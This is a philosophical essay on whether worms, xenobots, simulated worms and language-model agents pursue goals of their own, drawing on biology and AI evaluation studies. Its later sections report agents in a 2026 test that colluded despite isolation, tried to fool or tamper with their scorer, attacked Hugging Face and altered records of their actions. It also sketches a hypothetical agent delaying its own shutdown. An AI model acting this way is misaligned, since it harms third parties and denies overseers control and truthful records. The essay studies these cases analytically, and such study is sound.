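Most of the debate about Swampman concerns teleosemantics, the view that what a mental state represents depends on biological functions. Supporters of this view generally take a thing's function to be what some natural process selected it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. The arguments also apply fairly directly to goals.

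*Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (Papineau, 2022) defends the historical view by comparing representation with water. Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. This liquid would be fake water and would not show that chemistry is wrong about water. In the same way, Swampman would be a fake representer, because real representers all turn out to have a history of selection. By this reasoning, the copy of the worm only appears to have a goal.

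Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison fails. The composition of water explains why it flows and has no colour, but an animal's ancestry doesn't explain what its nerves will do now. Its present structure explains that, and the copy has the same structure. Papineau replies that Schulte has considered too narrow a range of natural kinds, and that a shared history can also unify a kind. But he concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. He also says his defence depends on swamp creatures being imaginary, because if there were plenty of them, selection would not be the essence of representation. This has the odd consequence that whether the worm's crawl has a goal depends on how many other accidental animals there are.

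Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, accepts that an imaginary creature like Swampman is a poor example of a scientific kind, but thinks it can show which facts our explanations depend on. Similarly, cardboard isn't prey, but frogs snap at cardboard cut-outs that move like insects, which shows that they don't rely on most features of a real fly. Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either laboratory which one it has. Both would build equally good models of how their subject remembers and finds its way. If Swampman's lack of a history makes no difference to the explanations, they don't depend on that history.

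We can do the same with two worms, one a copy of the other. Both laboratories would give the same account of how their worm escapes the lamp. They would go wrong about the copy only when explaining why it has nerves that respond to heat. Richmond allows for this. He claims only that history is irrelevant to representational explanations of what an organism can do, and he grants that it matters to explaining how the organism's brain evolved.

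Some defenders of selection reply that Swampman soon acquires a history, because learning and survival during his first morning also count as selection. Richmond answers that we could examine him in the laboratory before then. On Binswanger's account, the defenders' reply would make the copied worm's second escape goal-directed but not its first, the same odd result as for the first worm to inherit the wiring. More plausibly, both escapes had a goal, but only the second was partly caused by a past success.

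Lightning may be unable to produce such a duplicate. Millikan reports that biologists complain that large molecules do not form just because the right pieces collide. She jokes that a swamp could perhaps produce a man by running his decay in reverse, but that he would then run backwards too, including his digestion. *Functions and mental representation* gives a less fanciful example, in which genetic engineering produces human-like individuals who are not products of natural selection in the required sense. It concludes that functions should not depend on history. Engineers have not made such people, but they have made bodies that natural selection did not shape.

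### Frog cells in a shape from a computer

These bodies are called xenobots, after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, began with a computer search that built random bodies from two kinds of simulated block, one contracting and one passive. The program measured how far each body travelled in ten seconds, deleted the slower ones and replaced them with altered copies of the faster ones. The team ran this search 100 times from different starting populations. They kept designs that still moved well when the contractions were randomly timed, and discarded those that would be hard to build.

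The first designs did not work in practice because they bounded along with no part touching the ground for 47 per cent of each stride, which the real tissue could not do. After changing the simulation, the team took stem cells from early frog embryos, let them clump together, and carved the clump with forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick. They added cells that grow into heart muscle where the design had contracting blocks. The finished body was less than a millimetre across and could move in water for days or weeks without food.

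Kriegman and colleagues built six bodies to one design and blocked the growth of cilia, the tiny beating hairs on frog skin, so that only muscle could move them. In 27 ten-minute trials, the bodies' movement matched the predicted direction more closely than chance would explain (*P* < 0.01). When the team turned the bodies upside down for 22 more trials, the bodies covered much less ground, as the simulation had predicted, so the movement came from their shape and not merely from having muscle.

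Xenobots also closed wounds in later experiments by Blackiston and colleagues, described in *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*. The researchers cut roughly halfway through spherical xenobots with a scalpel. Cells moved toward the wound and its edges contracted. Within 15 minutes the wound had closed and the body was round again. None of the xenobots died.

Spheres that swam with cilia and had no muscle pushed loose frog stem cells in a dish into piles, and large enough piles grew into new swimming spheres. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, call this replication and stress that the ability did not have to evolve specifically or be added by genetic manipulation. With 25 to 150 cells per square millimetre, four of five trials produced only one new generation, and the fifth produced two. A computer search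 then found a better shape for the parents, a ball with a mouth like Pac-Man's. According to the University of Vermont, these parents had descendants down to great-great-grandchildren.

*Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* reports that windpipe cells from adult donors, which had spent decades in a flat lining, formed moving bodies without any change to their genes. This suggests that the ability to form such bodies is not limited to the unusually adaptable cells of frog embryos.

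### Whose goals a xenobot has

The people who make these things have not agreed on what to call them. *Biological Robots* says that "reconfigurable organisms" was the formal name, and treats the choice between "robot" and "organism" as less pressing than the problem of design. Considering moving, healing and replicating separately helps with the question of goals.

The muscle-driven xenobot moves because its makers wanted something that moved. It has no known way to steer toward anything it needs. Under a heat lamp, it would keep pushing against the dish and would leave the beam only by luck. It lives on the yolk inside its cells, so travelling further does not get it more food. Its movement is therefore a derived goal, even though living muscle produces it.

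It is also a selected effect, though an unusual one. The design exists because earlier designs moved far, and the program made it by copying them with changes, so it comes close to satisfying both Wright's and Millikan's accounts of function. But the program kept the faster designs because the researchers had set it to do so. No simulated body got more food or lived longer by moving faster. Selection can therefore give a shape a function even when the body with that shape has nothing to gain or lose by performing it. The program that learned through reward to avoid a hot square likewise had nothing to gain or lose by avoiding it.

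Healing is a better candidate for an intrinsic goal. A wounded xenobot restores itself with its own energy, and it would probably die sooner if it did not. Kriegman and colleagues go further, saying that their organisms maintain the configuration the experimenters imposed. If so, the cells would be working toward a body that no frog ever had. But the same paper reports that clumps of stem cells tend to close small gaps, which is why the team rejected designs with narrow notches. A clump that fills a notch its designer wanted is closing it like any other small gap, and does not seem to be aiming at the design. One could test this by cutting a piece off an irregular xenobot and seeing whether it regrows the irregular shape or rounds itself off.

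Replication gives the least evidence of a goal. The spheres gather loose cells because of how they swim, and they sweep up debris too. Experimenters supplied the loose cells, which are most of what a new body needs. The Pac-Man-shaped parents also produced round offspring, so they did not pass on the shape that made them good at replicating. Because such differences were not inherited, selection could not favour better replicators among the spheres, whereas it could among the litter-collecting robots that copied themselves.

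A xenobot is living cells in a new arrangement, and the goals we have good evidence for are mostly those of the cells. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* emphasises that one frog genome can lead to either a tadpole or a xenobot, depending on the surroundings. The cells are remarkably adaptable, but this does not show that the new body has purposes of its own. Nothing in the materials rules that out either. If engineers gave a xenobot a way to sense food, swim to it and digest it, its body would act to meet its own needs, and it would be hard to see why a computer's part in choosing its shape should count against its having purposes.

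### A roundworm in a computer

A simulated worm is supposed to keep a living worm's organisation without its living cells. Nobody has simulated a whole earthworm. The usual subject is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long, whose common, hermaphrodite form has 302 nerve cells. In 1986, after years of tracing its nerve connections through electron-microscope images, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of them. The animal also suits the heat-lamp question because it backs away from harmful heat and, within a comfortable range, tends to move toward the temperature at which it last found food.

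A programmer cannot tell from a wiring diagram how strong each connection is, or even whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. The diagram also leaves out chemical signals that drift between unconnected cells. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from those expected from the anatomy, partly because of these drifting chemicals.

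OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole body and nervous system of the nematode *C. elegans*. It produced one program for the nervous system and another that models the body as a mass of soft particles in fluid. The simulated body crawls and swims convincingly, but in the project's best-known demonstrations programmers, not the simulated nerves, supplied the wave of muscle contraction.

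Smaller models have sometimes explained more than larger ones. In 2012 Jordan Boyle, Stefano Berri and Netta Cohen simulated a roundworm with a simplified nerve circuit, in which stretching the body affects the nerves that bend it, much as a pull on the thread drove the rear half of Friedländer's earthworm. A living roundworm bends nearly twice a second in water but much more slowly on a gel. The simulated worm changed gait in the same way when its surroundings became stickier, although it had no separate programs for swimming and crawling.

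In 2024 a group at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm, which joins a detailed model of 136 neurons to a soft body with 96 muscles. The group adjusted the connections to match recordings from living worms. The simulated worm zigzags toward food, as real ones do. But it has fewer than half of the animal's neurons and reproduces only a small part of its behavior.

Researchers have also simulated the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 125,000 neurons of its brain and correctly predicted which ones take part in feeding and grooming. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues described a simulated fly body that walks and flies, but its controller is an artificial neural network trained for the purpose. As of 2026, no one has demonstrated a simulation that reproduces the full behaviour of any animal, even a roundworm, which feeds, lays eggs,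 learns and ages.

These simulations model how a worm steers, but they omit metabolism, which is why a worm needs to steer. This is their most important omission for the question of goals. The simulated worms generally do not digest what they reach, and their muscles do not waste away if they fail to reach it.

### A simulated lamp and a real one

Suppose everything missing from the simulation were added, so that a simulated worm under a simulated lamp dried out and died unless it crawled away. John Searle's 1980 argument against claims about thinking computers applies here too. A simulation reproduces the pattern of a process but not its physical effects, which is why nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench us or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. Fleeing heat requires heat and a body that moves away from it. The computer contains neither the lamp's heat nor a crawling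 worm, so the simulated worm does not flee.

Functionalists hold that something is a mental state, or the pursuit of a goal, because of the role it plays between inputs, other states and outputs. They argue that some simulations are examples of what they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and two computers that simulate a chess match have played chess. David Chalmers argued in 1996 that this holds whenever the thing simulated depends only on a system's pattern of causes and effects. Adding depends only on that pattern, but rain also has to be wet, so a simulation of rain is not rain.

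Pursuing a goal seems to be partly like adding, which a computer simulation can actually do, and partly like rain, which it can only represent. The simulated worm really selects its moves by how they affect a number, the simulated temperature. Changing that number in the right way would show what the worm controls, just as moving the lamp did for the cart. In this limited sense the worm has a target, and Searle's argument does not refute that.

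Nothing a simulated worm does protects the computer on which its existence depends. If the laptop running the simulation overheats under a real heat lamp, the worm may still be lying safely in simulated soil. It may also be crawling away from simulated danger while the processor stays cool. If the worm "dies", the programmer can reload it from a file. A functionalist could reply that the worm's existence depends on its simulated body, and that its death is real as long as nobody reloads it. That would be a good reply if a pattern in memory can have needs of its own, but it is less convincing when the computer would maintain the pattern just as easily under rules that let dry worms live forever.

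A robot body removes part of the difficulty, because both the movement and the obstacles are real. In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of OpenWorm's contributors, connected a simplified program based on the roundworm's wiring diagram to a Lego robot. A sonar sensor stimulated the simulated neurons that detect touch on the nose, and the activity of the simulated muscles set the speed of two wheels. The robot drove forward, and stopped and backed up when it came near a wall. It was only a rough likeness of a worm, though, since it moved on wheels and many simpler circuits would also make a robot back away from walls.

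The wiring also contributed less than the demonstration suggests. In 2018 Mathias Lechner and colleagues took a model of the circuit that a roundworm uses to back away from a tap and, by training new connection strengths, used the same wiring to park a small rover.

If someone gave the Lego robot a heat sensor, it could flee from a real lamp. Unlike an earthworm, it does not breathe through moist skin, so it would not need to flee for that reason. But Busbice copied its wiring from roundworms, which have it because it helped them survive. Taken literally, Binswanger's definition might therefore count the robot's retreat as goal-directed, because the survival value of past retreats is among its causes. He could require that the benefits went to the agent's own ancestors. Without that restriction, a theory meant to tie goals to life would attribute a goal to a toy that needs nothing, but not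 to the lightning-made worm, which will die if it stays where it is.

### Whether anyone could model a worm well enough

All this assumes that a complete simulation is possible. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that for complex living systems it is not. Their main target is artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a person. In a shortened form, the argument runs:

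1. The only way to build such a machine is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system is a complex system.
5. So nobody can build the machine.

They accept that living things obey the laws of physics, but they think the obstacle is mathematical, and they compare hoping to overcome it to hoping to build a perpetual motion machine. They say that machines will never match even a crow. If a roundworm is complex in their sense, the second and third steps would also rule out a faithful simulation of it.

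Chalmers had argued the opposite in 2010, that the brain is a machine and that we will eventually be able to emulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that he overlooks the difference between machines and organisms, and that even a single-celled microbe has too many interacting molecules to model. A 2012 simulation is some evidence against so strong a claim. Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues simulated the life cycle of a very small bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, with 28 linked models that covered all its known genes. The simulation predicted which genes the bacterium needs to survive with about 79 per cent accuracy.

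The second step of the argument is the weakest, because "predicts" can mean either forecasting what a particular system will do or reproducing how such systems typically behave. Suppose a second pendulum hangs from the end of a pendulum, and a small error in our measurement doubles every second. An error of one micrometre becomes about a metre after 20 seconds, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. We cannot predict where this pendulum will be in a minute, but we can simulate one that swings as such pendulums do. Likewise, a simulated worm only has to behave as a worm might. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that living systems keep changing, so data about their past do not determine even their typical behaviour. This is a serious difficulty for simulating a person over a lifetime, but much less of one for simulating ten minutes of a roundworm's crawling.

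According to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), Smith and Landgrebe also hold that machines cannot have a will, because every application of AI rests on human intentions, including the intention to produce random outputs. Yet nobody intended the CoinRun program to run past the coin, so human intentions do not determine everything a machine steers toward. Steering toward something unintended still falls well short of having a will.

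Even if a complete model of a living thing is impossible, engineers may not need one. Kriegman and colleagues did not know how the heart cells in their xenobots would time their beats, so they simulated the timing as random noise. In the real xenobots, the cells synchronized on their own, which helped the xenobots move. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about software, so it sets no limit on what people might build out of cells they only partly understand.

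## Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one word or part of a word at a time. It is not modelled on any organism. By itself, it can describe how to get an earthworm out of the heat but cannot move one. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools that carry out actions specified in some of its text.

Suppose someone puts an agent in charge of a box of earthworms under a heat lamp and instructs it to keep the soil below 20 °C. The agent has two commands, one to read a thermometer and one to dim the lamp. The loop works like this:

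1. Ordinary software sends the model the instruction, a description of the commands and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model produces text, which often includes some reasoning and ends with a command, such as the one that reads the thermometer.
3. The software recognises the command and carries it out.
4. The software adds the result, say 24 °C, to the record and returns to the first step.

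On the next pass the record contains the reading, so the model may produce the command that dims the lamp. On the pass after that it may check the thermometer again. The feedback runs through the soil, as the cart's ran through the room. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how its network responds, usually stay the same throughout. Whatever the agent has found out since it started is in the record, so if someone deletes the record, the next run has no information about the worms.

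The software has to supply the result of a command, because a model can write a thermometer reading as easily as a request for one. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested some models that reason at length before answering and found that they often invented the environment's replies to their commands.

A thermostat could also keep the box cool. But if the dimmer breaks, the thermostat goes on sending the same signal, while the agent may read the error message, try another command or write to someone who can move the box.

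### Where the goal might be

The most obvious candidate for the agent's goal is the one stated in its instruction. This is clearly a derived goal, since one person wrote it and another can rewrite it. If the instruction is changed to keep the soil above 20 °C, the same model will turn the lamp up. But the instruction has no effect on the soil unless an agent carries it out, and it doesn't determine how hard the agent will try or what it will refuse to do.

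Those things depend largely on training. A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. This is supervised learning, as with AlexNet, so by Butlin's standard it gives the model no goal. Developers then usually train the model further with rewards, for example for giving answers that people prefer or for completing tasks. This training meets Butlin's condition when one reward depends on a whole series of the model's moves. Everitt and colleagues note that developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and may also train them to keep their answers short and finish on time. An agent told to measure something precisely may therefore also have a trained tendency to hurry.

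A goal might also lie in the model's internal states, the patterns of activity in its network while it runs. If one pattern represented cool soil and helped produce the commands to cool the soil, the agent would have the kind of internal representation that Okasha suggested goal-directed processes might share, though the earthworm may lack one.

The goals in these places can differ. In CoinRun, the learned goal differed from the rewarded one. A language-model agent also has an instruction, so there are more ways its behaviour can differ from what anyone intended.

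### Noisy blocks

Everitt and colleagues wanted to know how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal in its instruction. Earlier measures, including the one based on predicting a mouse's choices, gave a low score to a system that tried hard and played badly. Everitt and colleagues compare a model with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

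In one task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. Suppose that random choices give towers averaging 15 cm, that the model could average 17 cm with the measuring skill it has, and that it actually averages 16.4 cm. Its score is (16.4 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.7. A model that makes full use of its measuring skill scores 1, even if that skill is poor.

The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The agent can measure them any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. If it measures a 9 cm block and an 8.5 cm block once each, it will mistake the shorter one for the taller about a third of the time. With nine readings of each, it will do so about one time in nine. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers gave it a task that involved only measuring. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured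 that well while building.

The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer did not matter made it do worse.

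Another task tested persistence by having the agent arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. One action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the agent. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built about as well here as when building was their only task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Since they all had the same instructions, the differences must come from the models. A model seems to get its target from the instruction and much of its persistence from training. But a low score does not show that a model has no goal, because a model with a trained tendency to finish quickly would also skip measurements. The models tested were also from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are little evidence of how persistent later agents are.

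### A key that opens nothing

A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also examined the model's internals. It had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on a grid given as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The main experiment used ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

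The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. But its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped its start and goal, so it was responding to where the goal was. The program that learned to avoid the hot square would have failed this test, because it had learned a route.

The researchers then added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. On another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent when there was no key, a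 difference that could be due to chance.

This resembles the game in which a program kept collecting keys after it had opened every chest. But the language model's instructions explained what keys and doors were, so it had some reason to treat a key as relevant. One could distinguish a trained attraction from a reasonable guess by telling the agent that the key opens nothing and seeing whether it still goes to the key.

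Arghal and colleagues used probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the moves the agent was about to make. After the model had written out its reasoning, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The agent's moves broadly fitted the map, which is some evidence that the model did use it. So the agent comes closer to having an inner state that represents its end than the earthworm is known to. But the researchers chose that end, a square on the grid, and the model doesn't benefit from reaching it.

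### The case that agents have no goals of their own

That last point is central to *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023), which contrasts organisms with algorithms in three ways. Organisms make themselves, so their most basic goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave them that goal. Organisms are also embodied: their symbolic and physical sides cannot be separated, whereas engineers design computers to keep software apart from hardware. Finally, organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading and the problem itself may be unclear, while an algorithm operates in a small world of well-defined data.

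Unlike the worms it looks after, the agent does not make or maintain itself. Nothing it does repairs or powers its computer, and if the soil overheats, the worms die but the model's weights don't change. This is partly because the software is separate from the hardware. The same weights can run on a thousand machines at once, and destroying one machine leaves the other copies intact.

The contrast between large and small worlds is less convincing once a model has tools. A web page it opens may be false, and an error message may have several causes. Jaeger could reply that everything still reaches the model as text from a fixed vocabulary, but the signals in a worm's nerve cord also come in a fixed form. A signal is ambiguous when different things could have caused it, and that applies to an error message as well as to warm skin.

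Jaeger concludes that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, so it either acts on behalf of a true agent or does not act at all. This does not follow, since nobody wanted the CoinRun program to run past the coin.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, compare AI systems with a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They say basic agency requires a system to respond to its environment, act without constant direction and change its behaviour through experience. They think current systems do not qualify because they work within objectives that others programmed and cannot learn from what happens to them in use. Whether the second reason holds depends on the time scale. A model with fixed weights learns nothing from one run to the next, but an agent that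 reads an error message and tries something else has changed its behaviour through experience within that run.

The first reason would also count against the worm, which inherits its withdrawal from heat. Formosa and colleagues can answer that the worm's withdrawal serves the worm, but then their argument depends on self-maintenance, as Jaeger's does. They require more for full autonomy, including the ability to examine and revise one's values. They compare current systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. The comparison is apt, though such people do have goals and can pursue them with great determination.

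In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (*Organisms*, 2025), Noble and Noble look for the difference between organisms and AI in how living things use chance. When the immune system meets a new infection, some of its cells mutate rapidly and it keeps the variants that work. Noble and Noble find similar uses of chance at every level, from the channels in cell membranes to decisions in the brain, and compare an organism's choices to poker rather than chess. Language models also use chance, since they usually pick each word at random from those to which the network assigns a high probability. Noble and Noble hold that adding randomness to an algorithm does not reproduce what organisms do. They may be right, but it is unclear why pursuing a result should require chance at so many levels.

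In an August 2026 essay that draws on Rand, Donway uses introspection to support his case against "agentic" machines. We notice that we can choose to concentrate on a question or evade it, and he takes this as evidence that our thinking is not a mechanical output. But even if he is right about human thought, the agent with the lamp could still pursue a result, as an earthworm can.

### Agency in several dimensions

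Other philosophers treat agency as something a system can have more or less of, and in different respects. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five:

- Goal-directedness: aiming for certain states in many situations and despite disturbances.
- Autonomy: functioning without someone else's intervention and, at higher levels, relying on learning.
- Efficacy: affecting the world without someone else having to act on the output.
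- Planning: making decisions that depend on one another over time.
- Intentionality: acting for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons.

Dung does not think we can always say which of two systems has more agency, since each may be ahead in some respect. Applying his dimensions to three cases gives roughly this result:

| | Earthworm | Chatbot without tools | Agent with tools |
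|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Leaves heat by various routes | Produces text that fits | Pursues its task through setbacks |
| Autonomy | Starts by itself and learns a little | Waits for each prompt | Needs an instruction, then carries on |
| Efficacy | Moves its own body | None unless a person acts on the text | Whatever its tools allow |
| Planning | Little evidence | Can write a plan | Can write a plan and carry it out |
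| Intentionality | Little evidence | Disputed | Disputed |

The chatbot and the agent may contain exactly the same model. Putting the model in a loop with tools gives it efficacy and some autonomy without changing its weights. What a language model can do therefore depends on what someone has connected it to, which people often overlook when they argue about its abilities.

Chai and Railton (2025) take a similar view in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026. They list seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, expecting results, deciding, planning, learning and doing all this more or less independently. A sponge larva has a few of them, since it swims toward light and finds a place to settle on a reef. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, so long as we remember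 how limited it is. They say that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, which are free only to choose sub-goals and plans. An agent told to buy a cinema ticket, for example, might check the listings, read reviews and consider what its user liked before.

In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to do so in the current situation, and monitor whether it is working. The agent with the lamp has something corresponding to each part of this description. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) describes a series of quite different forms of agency in the animals on the line leading to humans, and suggests that AI research could learn from them. This suggestion is about what to build and does not imply that present models already work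 like any of those animals.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "agent". Jaeger and Railton could agree about everything a robot vacuum cleaner does, including that it never makes its own replacement parts, and Jaeger would still refuse to call it an agent. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, distinguish "agential" systems, which produce and maintain themselves and at present are arguably all organisms, from "agentic" systems, such as those built on language models, which give the impression of acting toward goals. They also warn that broad formal definitions of an agent can include thermostats and even soap bubbles. Having two words would help, but "impression" goes too far, because tests with blocks and keys can help to find out whether such systems really pursue results.

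Other disagreements are about facts. Jaeger says that no language model will ever set its own goals, while Chai and Railton say that agents already form sub-goals that nobody specified. Formosa and colleagues say that models cannot learn while in use, while Chai and Railton point to recent methods that let a model adapt as it runs. An agent that adopted an aim its instruction did not contain, and pursued it at length, would be evidence about whether language models can set their own goals, whatever we called it.

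### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

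No one had asked the agents to do this. Many of those that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness could not be used to break in. The agents soon found a way to produce the required proof without doing the task. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which METR believes was a mistake. They then spent much of their joint effort looking for a way to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR concludes that their main motive seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

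Words such as "motive" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote and did. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on METR's work, but METR did not check that report's claims.

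Like the raised floor in Macfarlane's maze, the impossible tasks took away the usual means of getting the result. When the agents could not break in as instructed, they looked for other ways to pass. The passing score stayed constant, and solving the task was only one way to reach it. METR's account also implies that the agents would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face if OpenAI had told them exactly how the scorer worked.

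The instruction started this behaviour but does not otherwise explain it. METR found agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. At least one other agent judged the activity malicious and declined. Training may explain more. If a model is rewarded for passing scores, and can usually pass only by doing the task, then its training has the same ambiguity as CoinRun, because it does not distinguish between learning to pass and learning to do the task. An impossible task separates the two, as moving the coin does in CoinRun. This hypothesis can be tested, and The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The agents' written reasoning is evidence about their internal states, but it is not a direct reading of the network, as a probe's output is.

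Jaeger's claim that an algorithm's goals come from outside holds only in a weak form. People set the task and the training, but the agents set themselves the goal of finding out about the scorer and pursued it together for days.

### Whether harm needs a goal of one's own

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that fears of AI domination confuse two meanings of "goal". In *What Does AI Want?*, he says that evolved creatures have bundles of fixed drives, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it, while AI systems have narrow targets that depend on the context and sit idle if nobody asks them anything. He and Simon Friederich had already defended a fairly reassuring view of AI evolution in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that natural selection could eventually produce machines with drives of their own, but argue that people have so far controlled which systems survive, much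 as breeders control dogs.

By the same reasoning, Boudry holds that language models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wings mislead predators has no idea what it is doing, but its genes spread because the trick works. Once a language model is in use, misleading people has no comparable effect.

METR's findings fit part of this. The agents focused on the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. A reader's comment on Boudry's essay describes the intrusion as a form of self-preservation, but METR's account of the motive does not require self-preservation. The episode also does not show that anything was at stake for the agents.

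But the harm did not depend on any of this. One way to state the reassuring argument is:

1. A machine can turn on people only if its interests conflict with theirs.
2. Only something with goals of its own has interests.
3. Language-model agents have no goals of their own.
4. So they cannot turn on people.

If "turn on people" means betraying them for one's own benefit, the first step is true, but the conclusion doesn't rule out other kinds of harm. The phrase could also mean acting against people's interests despite their efforts to prevent it. The first step is then false, as Hugging Face's experience shows. A system can do this kind of harm if it keeps pursuing some result, can change its methods when one fails, and has the means to do damage. Boudry partly accepts this when he says that a virus can cause havoc without wanting to kill anyone.

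He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that AI systems increasingly consist of many models that start up for short tasks, with no lasting, unified entity behind them. The agents in July fitted that description quite well. They were separate runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, but they coordinated. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Such tampering may not be deception by Boudry's definition, but it misleads an investigator just as effectively.

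Even behaviour that looks like self-preservation needs no drive to survive. Suppose the agent with the earthworms has to keep the soil cool for a week, and on the second day a technician schedules its computer to shut down. If the agent predicts that nothing will dim the lamp after the shutdown, and it has a command that would delay the shutdown, it has the same kind of reason to use that command as it had to dim the lamp. Chai and Railton warn that agents may form such sub-goals, including protecting themselves from interference, deceiving those who monitor them and diverting resources to themselves. None of this is inevitable, since the agent might have no such command or its training might have made it defer to technicians, but the lack of an intrinsic goal would not prevent it.

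A practical assessment of an agent should cover what result it pursues, how persistently it does so, what its tools can reach, and how many copies are running. Even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would have been 3.5 per cent of them, and a trial with a few dozen isolated agents could easily have missed the problem. More persistence is not always better. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles depend on agents being only partly goal-directed, since an agent should not use every means that would work.

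Machines with goals of their own would still be more dangerous in some ways. An agent assigned a task stops pursuing it when its operator ends the run or rewrites the instruction. A machine that gathered energy and copied itself, like those Hossaini fears, would need no instruction to continue, and changing its task would not stop it from spreading. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents for similar reasons. The ban is sensible, but it would not have covered the agents in July, which became dangerous within a few days when given a test they could not pass.

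Donway separates reasonable worries about AI, such as autonomous weapons and systems that find flaws in software, from the fear that it will "escape", which he blames largely on the industry's talk of digital minds. The intrusion partly fits both categories. It was a practical computer security problem, but it also involved machines getting past limits that people had set, with no sign that they had minds in his sense.

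### Who is responsible

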